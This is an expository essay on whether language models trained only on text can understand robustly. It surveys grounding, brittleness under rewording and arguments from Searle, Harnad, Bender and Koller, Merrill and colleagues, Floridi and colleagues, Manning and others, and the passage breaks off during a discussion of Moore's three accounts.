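# Can Language Models Trained Only on Text Understand Robustly? What Brittleness Shows and Whether More Input Channels Would Help

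## What the question is: text-only models, grounding and robustness

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and some models have learned from text alone, without images, sound or a body to act with. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys a heated dispute among AI researchers over whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Some people hold that a system trained only on text can never understand anything. Others think the patterns in text are enough for partial understanding. A third view is that understanding becomes stable only where several overlapping senses supply information about the same things.

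Part of the dispute is about a simple test in which someone asks a model a question, gets the right answer, and then asks it again in slightly different words. If the second answer is wrong, people naturally doubt that the model understood the question the first time. Whether that doubt is justified, and whether training on images and sound as well would have helped, depends on what is meant by several terms that people use loosely.

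### How a model learns from text

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Given the first six words of "She put the kettle on the stove", an untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its whole vocabulary. Training compares this forecast with the actual next token, "stove", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its computations) so that "stove" becomes slightly more probable in that place and the alternatives slightly less. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It falls from about 1.61 to about 0.69 when that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

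The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) say that GPT-3 and PaLM, two text-only models of the early 2020s, each have more than 100 billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of words. Nobody ever shows the model a kettle. But "kettle" appears in much the same contexts as "teapot" and "saucepan", and predictions improve when the vectors of those words lie close together. In the 1950s, linguists proposed that one can infer what a word means from the contexts in which it appears, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Next-token training applies something like it.

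Modern chatbots go through a further stage, fine-tuning, in which developers train the model towards norms such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. In a post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière attach some weight to this stage, because which answers count as accurate depends partly on how the world is. They also point out that the people who wrote the training text live in the world and write about it, so a model is linked to things indirectly through other people's words, much as most people are to quarks and ancient cities. "Text-only" therefore describes a model's input and leaves open how far that input connects the model to the world.

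### Five senses of grounding

Grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal states and the things in the world that they are about. The symbol grounding problem is the old puzzle of how a system that handles only symbols could have such a connection, and language models have revived it. The word "grounding" also has other uses, which are easily confused. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses, and most of the examples in the table below are theirs. The last column shows where a text-only model stands on each.

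| Sense | What it connects | Example | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | "Paris" with the city of Paris | In dispute |
| Sensorimotor | A word with stored perceptions and movements | "Football" with the action of kicking, the look of a pitch, the sound of a ball | Absent |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" | Present: training on text produces it |
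| Communicative | One speaker's use of words with another's | Asking someone to repeat an unclear remark | In dispute, since critics deny that a model has intentions to communicate |
| Epistemic | Words with a store of facts | MYCIN, an early medical program that searched its rules on blood infections | Available from an attached database, and perhaps from the model's own parameters |

Language models trained on text alone, with no images, sound or action, are usually called "ungrounded". The term is a little misleading because grounding has several senses. These models clearly lack sensorimotor grounding and clearly have relational grounding, but whether they have referential grounding is disputed. Concluding that a model's word "dog" is not about dogs because the model has never seen one shifts from the sensorimotor sense to the referential sense, and that step needs an argument.

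Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that the referential sense of grounding is the one that matters. If a system ties its word "football" to a stored image of a pitch, it has linked one internal representation to another, which doesn't explain what makes the image an image of any actual pitch. Linking words to other words, or to entries in a database, leaves the same question unanswered. Two speakers trying to agree on a common reference already need words that refer. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps this conclusion and argues that text-only models can have referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks the problem remains unsolved. He accepts the elimination but suggests that the other four senses are concepts about grounding rather than failed kinds of it.

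The physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, would not separate the referential and relational senses so cleanly for language models. On his account, people's dealings with things leave traces in how words relate to one another, and training turns those relations into numbers. If a model refers to anything, then, it does so through relations between words. He has in mind behaviour such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, but he does not take it to show that a model understands or refers as people do.

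Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns among pixels unless its training has favoured internal states that carry information about the things in the picture. If they are right, an extra input channel might make a system more robust without making its words refer to anything, and a system whose words do refer might still be brittle. They also say that a system can have states with content and still not understand language, so they are not claiming that grounding amounts to understanding.

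### Which models are text-only

The argument about text-only models applies to a smaller share of the field than it did when the dispute began. BERT, GPT-3 and PaLM learned from text alone, but in 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière were already listing OpenAI's GPT-4 as a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In their 2026 post, they say that language models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of larger systems that use tools. A modality, or channel, is one kind of input, such as text, images or sound. Models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, are the furthest from the text-only case. They are trained on images and language together with records of movement and signals about the position of the robot's own body.

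A model called an "LLM" was not necessarily trained only on text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term sometimes for language-only systems and sometimes for any large model of the same general design that handles language, code, images or commands to tools. A finding about "LLMs" therefore bears on ungrounded models only if the model tested was trained on text alone, which has to be checked for each model.

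The difference between training a model on images and giving it images during a test affects how to interpret the experiments. Suppose a researcher rewords a set of written questions, and a model that has also trained on images gets them wrong. The result shows that training on images did not prevent the failure. It provides little evidence about whether supplying images with the questions would help, because the model was given only text, and it cannot show what happens to models that have never had images.

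### Mere competence and robustness

A perturbation is a small change to an input that, unless stated otherwise, keeps the meaning and the right answer the same. For example, "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 35 minutes; when does it arrive?" might become "A train sets off at 9:40 and is under way for 35 minutes; what is its arrival time?" The answer to both is 10:15. Changing 35 to 45 would be a different sort of test, because it changes the right answer. Robustness is giving right answers on perturbed inputs and unfamiliar cases as well as on ordinary inputs. Its opposite is brittleness, where a slight change to the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mere competence is giving right answers on ordinary inputs, whether or not the answers stay right when those inputs are varied.

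The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". Dennett (2012), in *‘A Perfect and Beautiful Machine’*, credits the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces intricate organisms without understanding what it is doing. Before Turing, "computers" were people who had to understand some mathematics to do their jobs. He broke their work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without any understanding. A review in Prospect of one of Dennett's later books adds the example of the kingfisher, which allows for the bending of light in water when it dives but doesn't know it is doing so.

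Dennett's phrase contrasts competence with comprehension, whereas the argument about language models contrasts it with robustness. Robustness is attractive because it can be measured, but it does not prove understanding. In Dennett's own example, a computer's processor reliably adds when called upon, yet it does not know what arithmetic is. At most, one can infer a lack of understanding from a lack of robustness. Dennett also denies that there is a sharp line above which true comprehension begins. He writes that a small child "sorta" understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and he holds that competences add up to comprehension. On his view, brittleness could lower the degree of understanding one ascribes to a model without reducing it to zero.

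Linguists use "competence" in nearly the reverse way. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, they have used it to mean what speakers know of their language, as opposed to "performance", which is how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence has lost no competence. "Underlying capacity" is a safer name for what a system can do in principle, as opposed to what it does on a given test. A model may have the underlying capacity to solve a problem but fail on one wording of it, or it may pass a test without having that capacity.

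When researchers ask a model each question in several wordings, they can score its answers in three ways. Accuracy on the original inputs is the share of questions the model answers correctly as first written. Average accuracy over variants is the share of correct answers across all wordings of all questions. The strictest measure is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording. To define it formally, let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j and 0 otherwise. The score is the product of c(i, j) over all wordings j, averaged over all questions i.

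A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A model answers 100 questions, each in 5 wordings. In each wording, it gets exactly 90 questions right.

| Number of questions | Wordings answered rightly | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 of 5 | 350 |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 60 |
| 100 in all | | 450 of 500 |

Accuracy is 90% both on the original wording and on average across all five wordings. Neither figure shows that the model answers only 70 questions correctly in every wording, and that its success on the other 30 depends on the phrasing.

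Models that score 90% on each of five wordings of the same 100 questions can still be quite different. If a model fails the same 10 questions every time, its strict score, the share of questions it answers correctly in all five wordings, is 90%. It lacks competence on those 10 questions but is not brittle. If its 50 wrong answers fall on 50 different questions, the strict score drops to 50%. If each answer independently had a one in ten chance of being wrong, the expected strict score would be about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power).

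Adding wordings can lower the strict score but never raise it, so a published score over 5 wordings is not directly comparable to one over 20. Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same wording of a question may get different answers on different runs. Researchers need to run the original wording several times to tell how much of a drop in score comes from the rewording.

### The argument in four steps

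The argument that text-only models need more senses has four steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. The statistics of text give a model partial understanding of what the text is about. This depends on the dispute over whether text can give any understanding at all. If it gives none, other channels have nothing to make stable.
2. Robust understanding must survive changes to the input that leave the meaning alone. Here the question is whether failing under small changes really shows a lack of understanding, or only a poor performance by a system with the underlying capacity.
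3. Text-only models do not survive such changes. This is a matter for experiment: what rewordings, reorderings and irrelevant additions do to the answers of actual models, and how large the effect is in recent ones.
4. Several redundant channels would supply the missing stability. Redundancy means that information about the answer is present in more than one channel, as when a driver both sees a warning light and hears a buzzer. The test is whether a system with several channels stays right in a single-channel failure, when one of them is missing, noisy, misleading or deliberately altered and the others are sound.

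There is a gap between the third step and the fourth. Models might be both brittle and ungrounded without being brittle because they are ungrounded. They might instead be brittle because they learn shortcuts, regularities that give right answers on the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere, and a model can learn those from pictures as well as from text. The case for more senses therefore also needs evidence that the lack of grounding causes the brittleness. If it does not, a redundant channel could still be useful, just as a second opinion is useful whatever made the first one wrong, but its usefulness would not show that text alone had left the model without understanding.

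## The view that text alone cannot give understanding

Some people argue that text alone cannot give a language model any understanding. If they are right, images and sound would have to supply it from the start. They argue that a system could read any amount of text, predict it very well and still lack something that more text cannot provide, though they disagree about what is missing. Their argument does not depend on the mistakes of any particular model.

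### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a person who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the rules prescribe and sends back answers that would satisfy any Chinese reader, without understanding a word. A computer running a program also applies rules to symbols, so Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the person is only one part of the system and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese.

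*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues, to the contrary, that today's language models meet the conditions on which people attribute understanding to one another. One of those conditions is that a speaker's words have grounded meanings, so the argument needs an explanation of how a system could get grounded meanings from text.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that no system could gain understanding from text alone. He gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never reaches anything that the words are about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

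Harnad (2024) applies the argument to ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large*, through a conversation with GPT-4. He treats a dictionary as a network in which an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it helps define. A toy dictionary might define "large" as "big", "big" as "large" and "elephant" as "a large grey animal". Someone who already knows "big", "grey" and "animal" can work out the other two words, but someone who knows none of the five learns nothing. Harnad and his co-workers found that the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn every other word in a real dictionary by definition alone contains about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and all lie within a core of roughly a tenth of the dictionary.

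A person who has learned a suitable thousand words by dealing with the things they name can therefore learn the rest from text. Harnad argues that GPT-4 has learned none of its words this way, so it lacks grounding "completely, not partially". Its definitions can still teach a human reader a new word, because the reader already knows what the defining words stand for. Harnad calls the model's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words are on that of its compilers.

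Harnad treats GPT-4 as a purely verbal system, although it also accepts images. Pictures would probably not satisfy him, because he thinks people ground their first words by learning, through trial and error, to recognise kinds of things and to do the right thing with them, such as eating them or naming them. He asks for a robot that matches a person both in conversation and in what it can do in the world. Searle's argument fails against such a robot, because a person can carry out a program's steps by hand but cannot become the robot's sensors and limbs.

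Harnad thinks GPT-4 lacks both grounding and the feeling of understanding a sentence such as "The cat is on the mat". He admits that nobody can explain why a fully grounded robot would also need that feeling, and that he cannot fully explain how ChatGPT manages so much without grounding. He suspects that part of the explanation lies in regularities in language itself that are visible only in enormous quantities of text. *Understanding AI* (2024) draws a different conclusion from much the same observation. It argues that large bodies of text somehow mirror the world, and that a model trained on them already has an elementary semantic grounding.

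### Form, meaning and the octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) base their case against text-only understanding on what the training data contain. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. People produce forms for a purpose, such as informing somebody, getting something done or just being sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

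The conventional meaning of an expression, the part that stays the same wherever people use it, lies between the expression and the speaker's intent. A photographer who asks a sitter to "do a Napoleon" relies on the conventional meaning of the name, and the sitter has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Intents and conventional meanings both involve something outside language, such as a window to open, a date of birth, or the balance of a bank account. A text-only model receives the expressions but never the intents or conventional meanings paired with them. Bender and Koller conclude that it has too little information to learn either pairing.

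*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics often combine separate complaints when they say that models lack understanding. A critic might mean that nobody could learn meaning from form, that a model's symbols have no link to their referents, or that a model has no intentions and so cannot communicate. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A machine might learn what English sentences conventionally mean without wanting to tell anybody anything, so evidence about its intentions would not bear on the claim about learning.

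In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

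The octopus handles small talk well, because messages about how the day went serve mainly to keep the two people company, and a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks how to improve it. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build the catapult and see what goes wrong. It may notice that messages about coconuts and rope resemble earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, that is because A is the one making sense of the reply.

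Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus fails to give a useful answer, because that depends on what sticks and bears are like, and the earlier exchanges contain no answer it could copy.

### What kind of failure the octopus story predicts

The octopus fails when the situation is new. Bender and Koller say that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so a system working from form alone would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They conclude that its use of language must "eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are about. They do not say when or by how much, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

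If anything, the octopus story predicts that a text-only learner will cope well when a familiar question is slightly reworded. An octopus that has learned which words are interchangeable should manage when A writes "cord" for "rope", since its statistics are good for tracking such substitutions. A model that answers a question correctly but misses a paraphrase of it has a weakness that Bender and Koller's octopus need not have. Their paper also cites research on text-only models that had learned shortcuts, in which BERT's scores collapsed once other researchers removed telltale word cues from a test. But that evidence supports a different argument from the one about missing referents.

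Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. They framed it as a story in which a man cries for help and a survivalist replies, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he says to hold the sticks over one's head. The model had evidently learned which activities are associated with bears and sticks, but none of the advice would have helped. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number.

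Bender and Koller describe that sum as beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. They were wrong about the second part, because GPT-3, a much larger model also trained to predict text, could reliably add small numbers that same year. The bear question is harder to judge. GPT-2's nonsense is weak evidence for a claim about every possible text-only system. Sensible advice from a newer chatbot would also be only weak evidence against that claim, because people have written a lot about surviving bears. The claim also doesn't cover most chatbots, since Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and developers fine-tune chatbots in other ways.

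A model's success at a task does not count straightforwardly against the argument. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They say that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who reasons this way about each new achievement will never meet a counterexample. The argument then rests on a claim about the nature of meaning, which tests of behaviour can do little to settle. Bender and Koller do concede that models pick up a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning from text, and defenders of partial understanding challenge them on how much one can recover from that reflection.

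Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. They cite a remark in a 1976 study that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. In one experiment, infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell apart certain Mandarin sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. The children who learned had another person who looked at things with them. Bender and Koller use these findings to argue against learning from form alone. But television supplies both pictures and sound, so the findings also cast doubt on the idea that a second or third channel would be enough.

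### Code without its outputs

The octopus has to learn a language and also reason about catapults, so a critic could blame its failure on the reasoning. Bender and Koller therefore add a narrower case, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model sees only the code, with no compiler and no examples of what a program does with a given input. The meaning of a Java program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs, so somebody who understands Java can say what a program will print. Bender and Koller think it absurd to expect this of the model, because the information was never in its training data.

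A companion example gives the model English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which picture. The model is then shown a photograph and asked, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" It cannot answer because it never had a chance to connect the text with the images. This is perhaps the paper's most useful example for the question of whether more senses would help. If Bender and Koller are right, more channels help only insofar as they let the model link one channel to another.

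Colleagues objected that real Java code does contain information about what programs do, because it includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected result for a particular input. A model could treat these as worked examples. Bender and Koller accept this but say that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding as well as form. That reply seems too quick. A line such as "assert x == 3" shortly after "x = 3" is a pattern in the text like any other, and researchers can study whether a learner could exploit it without special equipment.

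### How much a learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied that question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner has something better than a corpus, an imaginary oracle that always answers correctly. The learner can ask it whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle returns 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Merrill and colleagues call these questions assertion queries, and the learner may ask any finite number of them. They reason that programmers and speakers of ordinary languages mostly assert what is true, so a large enough body of text would carry roughly the same information as the oracle's answers. For example, the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" works like an assertion in code.

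Merrill and colleagues ask whether such a learner can achieve what they call emulation. One program, the emulator, consults the oracle and turns each expression into a stored representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, takes two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. Emulation succeeds for a class of languages if a single pair of such programs decides correctly for every language in the class, every context, and every pair of expressions that can occur in that context. Emulation requires the learner to preserve sameness of meaning, but not to connect any expression with a thing. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning consists in picking out real objects, an ungrounded system plainly cannot have it.

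The argument then depends on whether a language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is strongly transparent, since "2+6" equals 8 wherever it is a complete part of a sum. Most programming languages are not, because "x" has the value 2 after "x = 2" and the value 3 after "x = 3".

For strongly transparent languages, emulation always succeeds. The emulator goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the given expression. Given "2+2", it gets a no for "0", "1", "2" and "3" and a yes for "4", so it stores the position of "4" in the list. Given "3+1", it also stops at "4" and stores the same position. The second program only has to check whether two stored positions are equal. The search always ends, because in the worst case the emulator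 reaches the original expression itself.

The result extends beyond sameness to other relations between meanings, including entailment, which holds from "fat cat" to "cat" but not the other way round. A single stored position cannot capture a one-way relation, so Merrill and colleagues have the emulator store a table for each expression. The table records whether the relation holds, in each direction, between that expression and every string up to it in the list. For any two expressions, the later one's table therefore contains the answer. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the expression, whereas the size of the stored position grew only in proportion to it.

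Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages based on Python. Each program defines a function, "leq()", which returns True if a visible number n is less than a hidden quantity M, and False otherwise. M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one language it is infinite. The learner must determine whether "leq()" and "True" have the same value in a program with a given n.

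Suppose it queries the oracle about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500, finds each time that the two expressions agree, and stops.

| n | Value of leq() if M is 501 | Value of leq() if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 500 | True | True |
| 501 | False | True |

The answers it has received are the same in both languages, so it stores the same representations for both. At n = 501 the right verdicts differ, but the program that compares the representations has the same input in both cases and must give the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of the languages. Asking more questions only raises the n at which it fails, because for any finite list of questions there is a finite M just beyond the largest n on the list. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version, in which "There is a number" comes before a sentence saying that n is less than that number.

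This standard is exceptionally strict. A single wrong verdict for any n, however large, counts as failure to emulate, whereas people who understand a language regularly make mistakes in it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish underlying capacity from performance, and they leave a probabilistic version to later work. They also note that the problem is easier if there is a largest n. The learner can then find M by repeated halving, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A learner that already knows M has no difficulty. The theorem therefore rules out perfect emulation across infinitely many possible languages, but a learner could still do very well on the programs that people actually write.

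English also differs from the model in ways that probably make the learner's task harder. In the formal setting, the surrounding text determines the value of an expression. In English, "the dog" may refer to whichever dog is in the yard, and no question about the text would reveal which one. Merrill and colleagues expect the impossibility result to hold despite this difference but have not proved it. A corpus also has many authors, who believe different things. Suppose two authors both think that sentences P and Q are false. If one of them instead thought Q was true, the other would still assert that P and Q have the same truth value, so the record of assertions could be the same even though someone now believes Q and no one believes P. If a corpus records only that some author would accept an assertion, a learner could not tell these two cases apart even by asking infinitely many questions.

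Text may, however, contain useful information besides assertions. Merrill and colleagues mention other habits of speakers and of the people who compile datasets, and they suggest treating each input modality as a further oracle, though they prove nothing about such combinations. A further modality might not help with their own example. A learner who could run the programs and read what they print would find out, for each n it tried, whether "leq()" is True. The oracle already gave that information, so the learner would be in the same position after any finite number of runs. Finite evidence cannot separate infinitely many possibilities, and this would stop some learners with senses as well. The theorem does establish that assertions need not be enough to fix meaning, so defenders of text need to do more than point to unit tests.

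### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) develop Harnad's charge that models are parasitic on their authors into a full theory. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that these models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the machine route, the person prompts a model and interprets the string it produces. The model's answer is sound if every claim it yields also belongs to the set from the human route. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, even though it omits water. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and Floridi and colleagues count the claim about soil as a hallucination.

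Their diagram of the two routes has one more arrow, which runs directly from the person to the world and stands for experience. The machine route has no such arrow. People who write "snow is white" have seen and handled snow, and they belong to a community that can ask them to justify what they say. Their texts are therefore meaningful before any model processes them. In the paper's words, "inheritance is not possession." The model extracts patterns in how people describe the world, and its answers are right where those patterns happen to match the facts.

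The missing arrow in the diagram is a premise, so the diagram does not prove this. Floridi and colleagues consider the complaint that their mathematics only restates intuitive ideas, and reply that it makes the dispute precise. Their philosophical arguments are in their replies to objections. Some philosophers hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and a model has a network of such relations. Floridi and colleagues answer that in people the whole network depends on perception and social practice. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training can give a model internal states whose function is to track things in the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such tracking is derivative, because the model found the pattern in texts by people who had done the tracking themselves.

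Floridi and colleagues treat images the same way. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues found that models learn to use a cue from a scene or caption to predict the matching word better than word co-occurrence alone would allow, and traced the effect to particular components inside the models. Floridi and colleagues argue that a pixel array is another human-made representation, so linking "Paris" to one still does not connect the word with the city. They say much the same of robots, whose sensors deliver digital data. If they are right, vision-language models and present-day robots also borrow their grounding, and adding input channels will not supply what text lacks.

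Unless this reply explains what makes human perception different, it applies to people too, since nerves carry signals from the eye to the brain and one could also call those representations. Floridi and colleagues appeal to experience, which they think people have access to and robots do not, but they also allow that it is contentious whether a rich enough connection between sensing and acting could one day count as grounding. Their treatment of testimony raises a similar problem. On their account, a person who has never been to Paris can be connected to the city by reading documents that other people wrote, and a language model has processed many of the same documents. The main remaining difference is that the person can make a commitment and answer for it, which a camera would not enable a model to do.

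The paper also claims that hallucinations follow inevitably from the lack of grounding. But the sources of error it lists are distortion when text is converted into tokens, bias in the dataset, faulty generalisation in training, ambiguous prompts, randomness in generating the answer, and misreading by the user. All of these could also affect a system that can see and touch things. The paper's definition of hallucination also differs from the ordinary notion of misunderstanding. When a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna gave a user correct advice on writing Python code, Floridi and colleagues counted the answer as a failure because nothing in the company's documents supported it. They raise the possibility that soundness is brittle, meaning that a model may be sound in one situation and unsound in a very similar one, but leave this for further investigation.

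## The view that text statistics give partial understanding

Floridi and colleagues accept that a language model extracts patterns in how people describe the world but deny that these patterns give it any meanings of its own. Defenders of partial understanding start from the same patterns but hold that knowing how a word connects with other words is part of knowing what it means. On this view, a system that has learned a vast number of these connections understands something, even if it lacks much of what people have.

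### Meaning as a web of connections

In the *Dædalus* essay *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) contrasts two accounts of meaning. The dominant one in linguistics and philosophy takes a word's meaning to be the things or situations it describes. The other, which language models put into practice, takes it to be the contexts in which the word appears. Manning thinks people often grasp a meaning only in part, so he disagrees with critics who say the second account is not a theory of meaning. He suggests that understanding a word consists in understanding its connections to objects or other words, and that denser connections make for better understanding.

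Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and would have a richer idea after hearing one played. Someone who has never seen, touched or heard one, but knows that it resembles an oboe, can connect the word with India, reeds and music. A third person has only met the word in a novel, where shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house before a wedding and a character dislikes the instrument's wail. This reader knows less about the object, but can still tell that it is some sort of pipe. The reader also knows something about its role in weddings, which someone who has only held one may not. Manning concludes that the reader's understanding of the word is not just a smaller part of the holder's.

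If understanding consists of such connections, models trained on text plainly have some. Manning explains that prediction produces them because a model fills in missing words better if it has picked up grammar, the connotations of words and facts about the world. For instance, having stored that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 helps a model supply the year in a sentence about his birth. Almost any knowledge that a text can express will improve performance on this seemingly trivial task.

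However, the shehnai example does not give Manning's view enough support, because a person who learns the word from a comparison with an oboe already knows some instruments at first hand. Under Harnad's dictionary argument, such a person can learn a new word from text. But a text-only model is like a reader who has never come across a shehnai, an oboe, a pipe or a wedding.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer this challenge in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts in the same mind. For example, someone who hears that a barn is larger than a shed and the shed is larger than a kennel can infer that the barn is larger than the kennel. A person who reliably draws such inferences understands a good deal of what "larger" means, regardless of which buildings they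 have seen. If conceptual roles constitute meaning, a web of concepts could be meaningful even if no words were first learned from things. Whether a model has meanings would then depend on how its internal states relate to one another, so knowing that it was trained on text would not settle the question.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a difficulty for any account of this kind. Many different webs could be internally coherent, so something must explain why a model has one that fits the actual world. They think only a link to the world itself can explain this. A defender of conceptual role could reply that the link runs through the people who wrote the training text, whose words fit together as they do partly because of how the world is. But that reply makes the world part of the account of meaning again.

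Manning thinks that models' word meanings are often very incomplete, and he wants developers to add images and other sensory data. His reason is that such data would add connections that text does not supply, as a recording of a shehnai would. Others favor sensory data because they think overlapping senses make understanding stable, but Manning does not claim in his essay that a recording would make a model's existing connections hold up better when somebody rewords a question.

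### Several kinds of understanding

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that critics of language models treat "understanding" as one thing when the word covers a family of related abilities, a mistake they call the singleton fallacy. Their examples include the word "door" and the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split". They distinguish four kinds of understanding.

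| Kind | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Using an expression correctly among other words | Writing an essay on acrobatics that mentions backflips in the right places |
| Referential | Identifying or picturing what the expression is about | Pointing to a door |
| Social | Working out what a speaker wants | Opening the door when somebody with a heavy load shouts "door!" |
| Performative | Carrying out the action, or at least trying to | Attempting the backflip |

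People can have one kind of understanding without another. Someone who answers the shout with "yes, it is" knows what a door is but has missed the request. Someone who takes the load instead of opening the door has misunderstood the words but still helped. Sahlgren and Carlsson say that a text-only model has only structural understanding, because its training aims at nothing else. They see no reason in principle to deny that this is real understanding. On their account, a model that also trains on pictures gains structural knowledge that spans both channels, and can match the word "door" with an image of one. They would call this visual understanding, but hesitate to call it referential.

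Sahlgren and Carlsson also criticise Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering a speaker's intent. On this definition, they say, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand language more fully than a model that comes close to people on reading comprehension tests, because the chatbot has a goal and sorts customers' replies into a fixed list of intents. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Bender and Koller could answer that putting a reply in one of a dozen categories falls well short of working out what the customer meant.

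They also argue that if what people mean affects what they say, a model can learn those effects from text. Meaning must affect what people say to some extent, since otherwise nobody could communicate. But effects do not always reveal their cause. In Merrill and colleagues' example of the hidden number, any finite set of true assertions fitted more than one language.

Sahlgren and Carlsson acknowledge that the models of their day failed at some linguistic tasks and sometimes "cheated" at others, but they blame the training methods then in use, not a limit in principle. They also place the burden of proof on critics, who should name something that people can do with language only if they have more than structural understanding. This challenge is reasonable, but if every failure is attributed to current models, no failure can count against the view that structure is enough. Bender and Koller's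 treatment of translation protects their own position from evidence in much the same way.

### Moore's three accounts

*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) compares three accounts of understanding human language. The first, understanding as mapping, holds that to understand is to have the right link between each form and its meaning. Moore attributes this view to Searle and to Bender and Koller, and says its supporters often imply that people have special access to meaning.

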